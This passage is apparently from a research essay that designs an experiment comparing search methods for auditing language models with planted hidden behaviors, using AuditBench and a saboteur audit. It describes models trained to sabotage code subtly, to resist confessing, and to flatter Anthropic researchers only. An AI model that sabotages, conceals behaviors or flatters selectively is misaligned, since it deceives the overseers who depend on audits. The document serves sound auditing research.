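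The agents also had trouble using good evidence. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, they often tried a useful tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat. They followed false leads, or saw the planted behavior and took it for an incidental quirk. An experiment on coverage should therefore record separately whether any transcript shows the behavior and whether the final report identifies it. Otherwise, a better search could look useless because the agent reading its results missed the evidence.

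AuditBench could also support a test of activation coverage, since the model's weights are public and a sparse autoencoder for it already exists. The autoencoder gave little benefit overall when the agent used it as an investigation tool. It did help with opposition to AI regulation, where a list of active features included several about AI governance and led the agent to ask about the subject. But the agent was reading features as clues, whereas activation coverage would use new features to choose scenarios.

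### The saboteur audit as a test

Treutlein and colleagues' sabotage experiment included three saboteurs and two benign models, so it measures false accusations, which AuditBench's main results do not. An auditor that calls every model a saboteur would catch all three saboteurs but also accuse the two benign models. The researcher who judged the models put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

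In its original form, though, this test can't show that guidance helps. The unguided search had already produced incriminating transcripts for all three saboteurs, so a guided search couldn't do better on that measure. A developer could instead measure how many audits each method needs to produce its first incriminating transcript. This would be informative for the two models trained on subtle sabotage, which committed obvious sabotage in less than 1% of replies on a set of real users' coding sessions. Three saboteurs are still too few to compare methods reliably.

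### Planted or natural failures

Software testers have learned to distrust artificial bugs. Schloegel and colleagues found that 17% of the papers they reviewed used LAVA-M, a benchmark with automatically inserted bugs. Testers now consider it flawed because its bugs are easy for fuzzers to find and don't resemble real ones.

Planted behaviors may have the same weakness. The best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs on AuditBench's document-trained models, but the gains from all three of the best tools largely disappeared on the conversation-trained models with the stronger training against confession. Both groups had the same 14 behaviors, so the difficulty depended heavily on how the researchers had planted them.

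Training a tendency into a model can also leave clues that might be missing when a tendency arises by itself. One AuditBench model gives overly positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaves normally with everyone else. When the agent had this model write messages as a user, some of them introduced the user as an Anthropic researcher, much like the conversations in its training data. The agent could then send these messages back to the model and see its behavior change.

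*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two other auditing methods on AuditBench. It reports that the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's behavior are concentrated in a dominant direction of the weight changes. If planted behaviors also produce unusually distinct activations, activation coverage could work better on AuditBench than on an unaltered model.

Known natural failures avoid this problem but introduce bias. Böhme and colleagues warn that a benchmark of old bugs favors the fuzzers that found them and undervalues a fuzzer that is good at finding bugs the others miss. Reproducing the Hugging Face incident would be a poor test for similar reasons, and newer auditor models may have been trained on accounts of it.

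The fairest way to use natural failures is to identify them after the searches have run, as Böhme and colleagues did. A developer would run every search method on an ordinary model, pool the flagged transcripts, hide which method produced each one, and have reviewers confirm and group them. This requires no list of failures in advance, and a failure that every method misses doesn't favor any of them. But the counts will probably be small and noisy, like the bug counts on FuzzBench, so it makes sense to use planted behaviors for the main comparison and natural failures to check the result.

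### Five methods at the same cost

None of the studies discussed so far compares a coverage-guided alignment auditor with an unguided one using the same total compute. VeriGrey's comparison with and without tool-call feedback comes closest, but it tested planted instructions with known goals. Slocum and colleagues measured compute, but their reviewer used no coverage signal.

An experiment that fills this gap could compare five methods:

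| Method | How it chooses the next scenario |
|---|---|
| Plain repetition | It cycles through a fixed list of seed instructions |
| Diverse prompting | A model sees the earlier scenarios and writes a different one |
| Behavioral coverage | It varies stored scenarios that produced a new behavior category or class of tool call |
| Activation coverage | It varies stored scenarios that activated new sparse autoencoder features |
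| Shuffled coverage | It varies stored scenarios too, but chance decides which ones it stores |

Shuffled coverage is the placebo, like the random version of DARWIN. It stores as many scenarios as the behavioral method but picks them at random. For example, if eight audits in a wave of 50 show something new under the behavioral method, that method stores those eight scenarios, and the placebo stores eight random scenarios from its own wave of 50. Both methods then vary their stored scenarios using the same model and instructions. The model must also see the same kind of transcript in both methods, because reading what happened may help even without a coverage rule. If the activation method stores many more scenarios than the behavioral method, it needs its own placebo.

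A developer who has the resources to run a sixth method should add the transcript reviewer that Slocum and colleagues used, because it is a simpler source of feedback than a coverage signal.

Every method should get the same amount of money rather than the same number of audits. Schloegel and colleagues found four papers in which a new fuzzer got extra preparation time that the fuzzers it was compared with didn't get. The budget has to include the auditor, the target, the judge, the labeling model, the extra pass that collects activations, and the time people spend checking flags. If an audit costs 50 cents and labeling it adds 2.5 cents, $1,000 pays for 2,000 plain audits or about 1,900 labeled ones. The cost of training an autoencoder is harder to assign because many campaigns can share it, so it is best to report results with and without it.

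The methods should also use the same auditor model, judge, starting seeds and background material, since background material alone changed the scores in Slater and colleagues' experiments.

The outcome is the number of distinct confirmed misbehaviors. Reviewers shouldn't know which method produced a transcript, and they should group the flags from all methods together, so that each cause counts once per campaign. Misbehaviors that nobody planted should be counted separately. The developer should also report false alarms, since a method that finds one more misbehavior but sends reviewers 500 more false alarms may not be an improvement.

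Finally, the developer needs to tune the methods on one set of behaviors and test them on another. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 models that covered six of the 14 behaviors. Testing on other versions of the same six behaviors wouldn't be enough, because someone who has seen a behavior can write a category for it. The developer should therefore fix the category list, the classes of tool calls and the activation thresholds before anyone working on the methods sees the test behaviors.

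### How many campaigns to run

Suppose one campaign spends $1,000 on 20 models, each with a different planted behavior. In a pilot, campaigns that use plain repetition find six of the 20 behaviors on average, with a standard deviation of two. The developer wants to detect an improvement of 25%, or 1.5 more behaviors per campaign.

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the number of runs that the Mann-Whitney test needs. If q is the chance that a randomly chosen campaign with the better method beats one with the baseline, then each method needs about

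n = 1.80 / (q − 0.5)²

campaigns. The figure of 1.80 allows a 5% chance of a false positive and a 5% chance of missing a real improvement. If the results roughly follow a bell curve and vary equally for both methods, then

q = Φ(δ / (√2 × σ))

where δ is the improvement, σ is the standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. In the example, q = Φ(1.5 / 2.83) = 0.70, so n is about 45.

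| Improvement | Extra behaviors per campaign | Chance of beating the baseline | Campaigns per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 | 58% | 256 |
| 25% | 1.5 | 70% | 45 |
| 50% | 3 | 86% | 15 |

Five methods with 45 campaigns each would cost $225,000 and require up to 450,000 audits. At one audit a minute, the audits would take more than ten months, so the developer would have to run many campaigns in parallel. Accepting a 20% chance of missing a real improvement reduces the number of campaigns per method from 45 to 26. Looking only for improvements of 50% or more reduces it to 15. An improvement of 10% would be very expensive to detect and may be too small to justify building the signal.

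These numbers depend on the pilot's estimate of the standard deviation. If the true value is 2.7 instead of 2, each method needs 78 campaigns, and a pilot of five campaigns could easily be wrong by that much. Testing several pairs of methods also raises the chance of a false positive, so the developer should name one main comparison in advance. Behavioral against shuffled coverage is the obvious choice because it isolates the effect of the coverage signal.

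More campaigns can't make up for too few behaviors. Running the same 20 behaviors 45 times measures the methods precisely on those 20, but the result may not hold for others, just as a ranking of fuzzers on one program barely predicts their ranking on another. Böhme and colleagues recommend using at least ten programs to compare fuzzers. AuditBench would have only eight behaviors left after tuning on six, so this experiment would need at least 12 new ones to reach 20.

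Zhang and colleagues also recommend using pilots to find the programs that best distinguish fuzzers. Auditors can use a pilot to remove behaviors that every method finds, such as flattery in nearly every reply. But they should keep behaviors that plain repetition never finds, because a better search could help most with those.

### Reading the results

The main patterns have different practical consequences:

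| Result | What the developer should conclude |
|---|---|
| Behavioral coverage beats repetition but not shuffled coverage | Storing and varying scenarios helps, but there is no evidence that the signal does |
| It beats shuffled coverage but not diverse prompting | The signal works, but asking for variety may be just as good and is simpler |
| It beats all three | The signal is worth using on behaviors like these |
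| Activation coverage does no better than behavioral coverage | Reading the target's activations isn't worth the extra trouble |

A finding that coverage guidance is "no better" is informative only if the experiment was large enough to detect a difference that matters. The developer should therefore report the range of effects consistent with the data. A range from 5% worse to 8% better would suggest that guidance helps little, if at all, in this setting, but one from 20% worse to 60% better is too wide to tell whether it helps.

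The result also depends on the budget. Guidance relies on what earlier audits found, so it can help little in the first few dozen. In Böhme and colleagues' study, the ranking of fuzzers after one hour agreed only moderately with the ranking after 23 hours. The developer should record the number of confirmed misbehaviors at several points, such as after spending $100, $300 and $1,000. If the guided method has found fewer by $1,000 but is catching up, a longer campaign might reverse the result.

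If behavioral coverage does best on planted behaviors, the developer can compare it with diverse prompting and shuffled coverage on an ordinary model, counting the natural failures each method finds. This test is smaller and may not produce a statistically significant difference. But if behavioral coverage was clearly better on planted behaviors and then finds fewer natural failures than shuffled coverage, the developer should suspect that it has learned to detect traces of the planting.
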